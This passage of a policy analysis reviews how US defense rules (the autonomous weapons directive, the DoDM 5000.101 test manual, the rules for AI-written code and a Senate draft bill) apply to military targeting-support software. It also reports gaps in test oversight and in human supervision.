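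Just Security argues for tightening the existing definitions rather than overhauling them, because people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". One small change would be to treat software that nominates targets as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, wherever it runs. The directive's rules on testing, displays and monitoring would then apply, but the software would stay exempt from senior review as long as an officer really chose each target. The Pentagon could withdraw that exemption when officers do not normally have time to check the basis for a proposal. This would adapt the FDA's condition for military use, and trials with false targets could test whether officers meet it.

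### Other testing rules

Targeting software is still subject to some testing if the directive leaves it out, because the Pentagon's test manual for AI, DoDM 5000.101, also covers systems that are not weapons. The manual's emphasis on typical users suits decision support, although each programme still sets its own standards for passing.

Few outsiders check whether programmes test well. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports the Government Accountability Office's finding that in February 2026 the Pentagon's independent test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons and technology. After staff cuts in 2025, some remaining officers took on programmes outside their expertise, and the auditors warned that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense,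 *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

The instruction on mission software that took effect on 8 September also covers targeting programs. Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and review it for logical errors and safety problems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This review could catch a program that swaps two map coordinates. But a program with flawless code can still propose a school as a target if its records are out of date.

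The 2021 guidelines on responsible AI apply to such software too, but they are not binding. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Trump's June memorandum also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems. The passage on commanders' accountability in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties, so it offers little protection to foreign civilians near a target.

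The Senate committee's draft defense bill would do more, because it covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would require that people be able to supervise these systems, receive adequate data about them, intervene and take manual control. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could reveal errors that no single officer would recognize. The bill would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not forbid using it to choose the weapon's targets.
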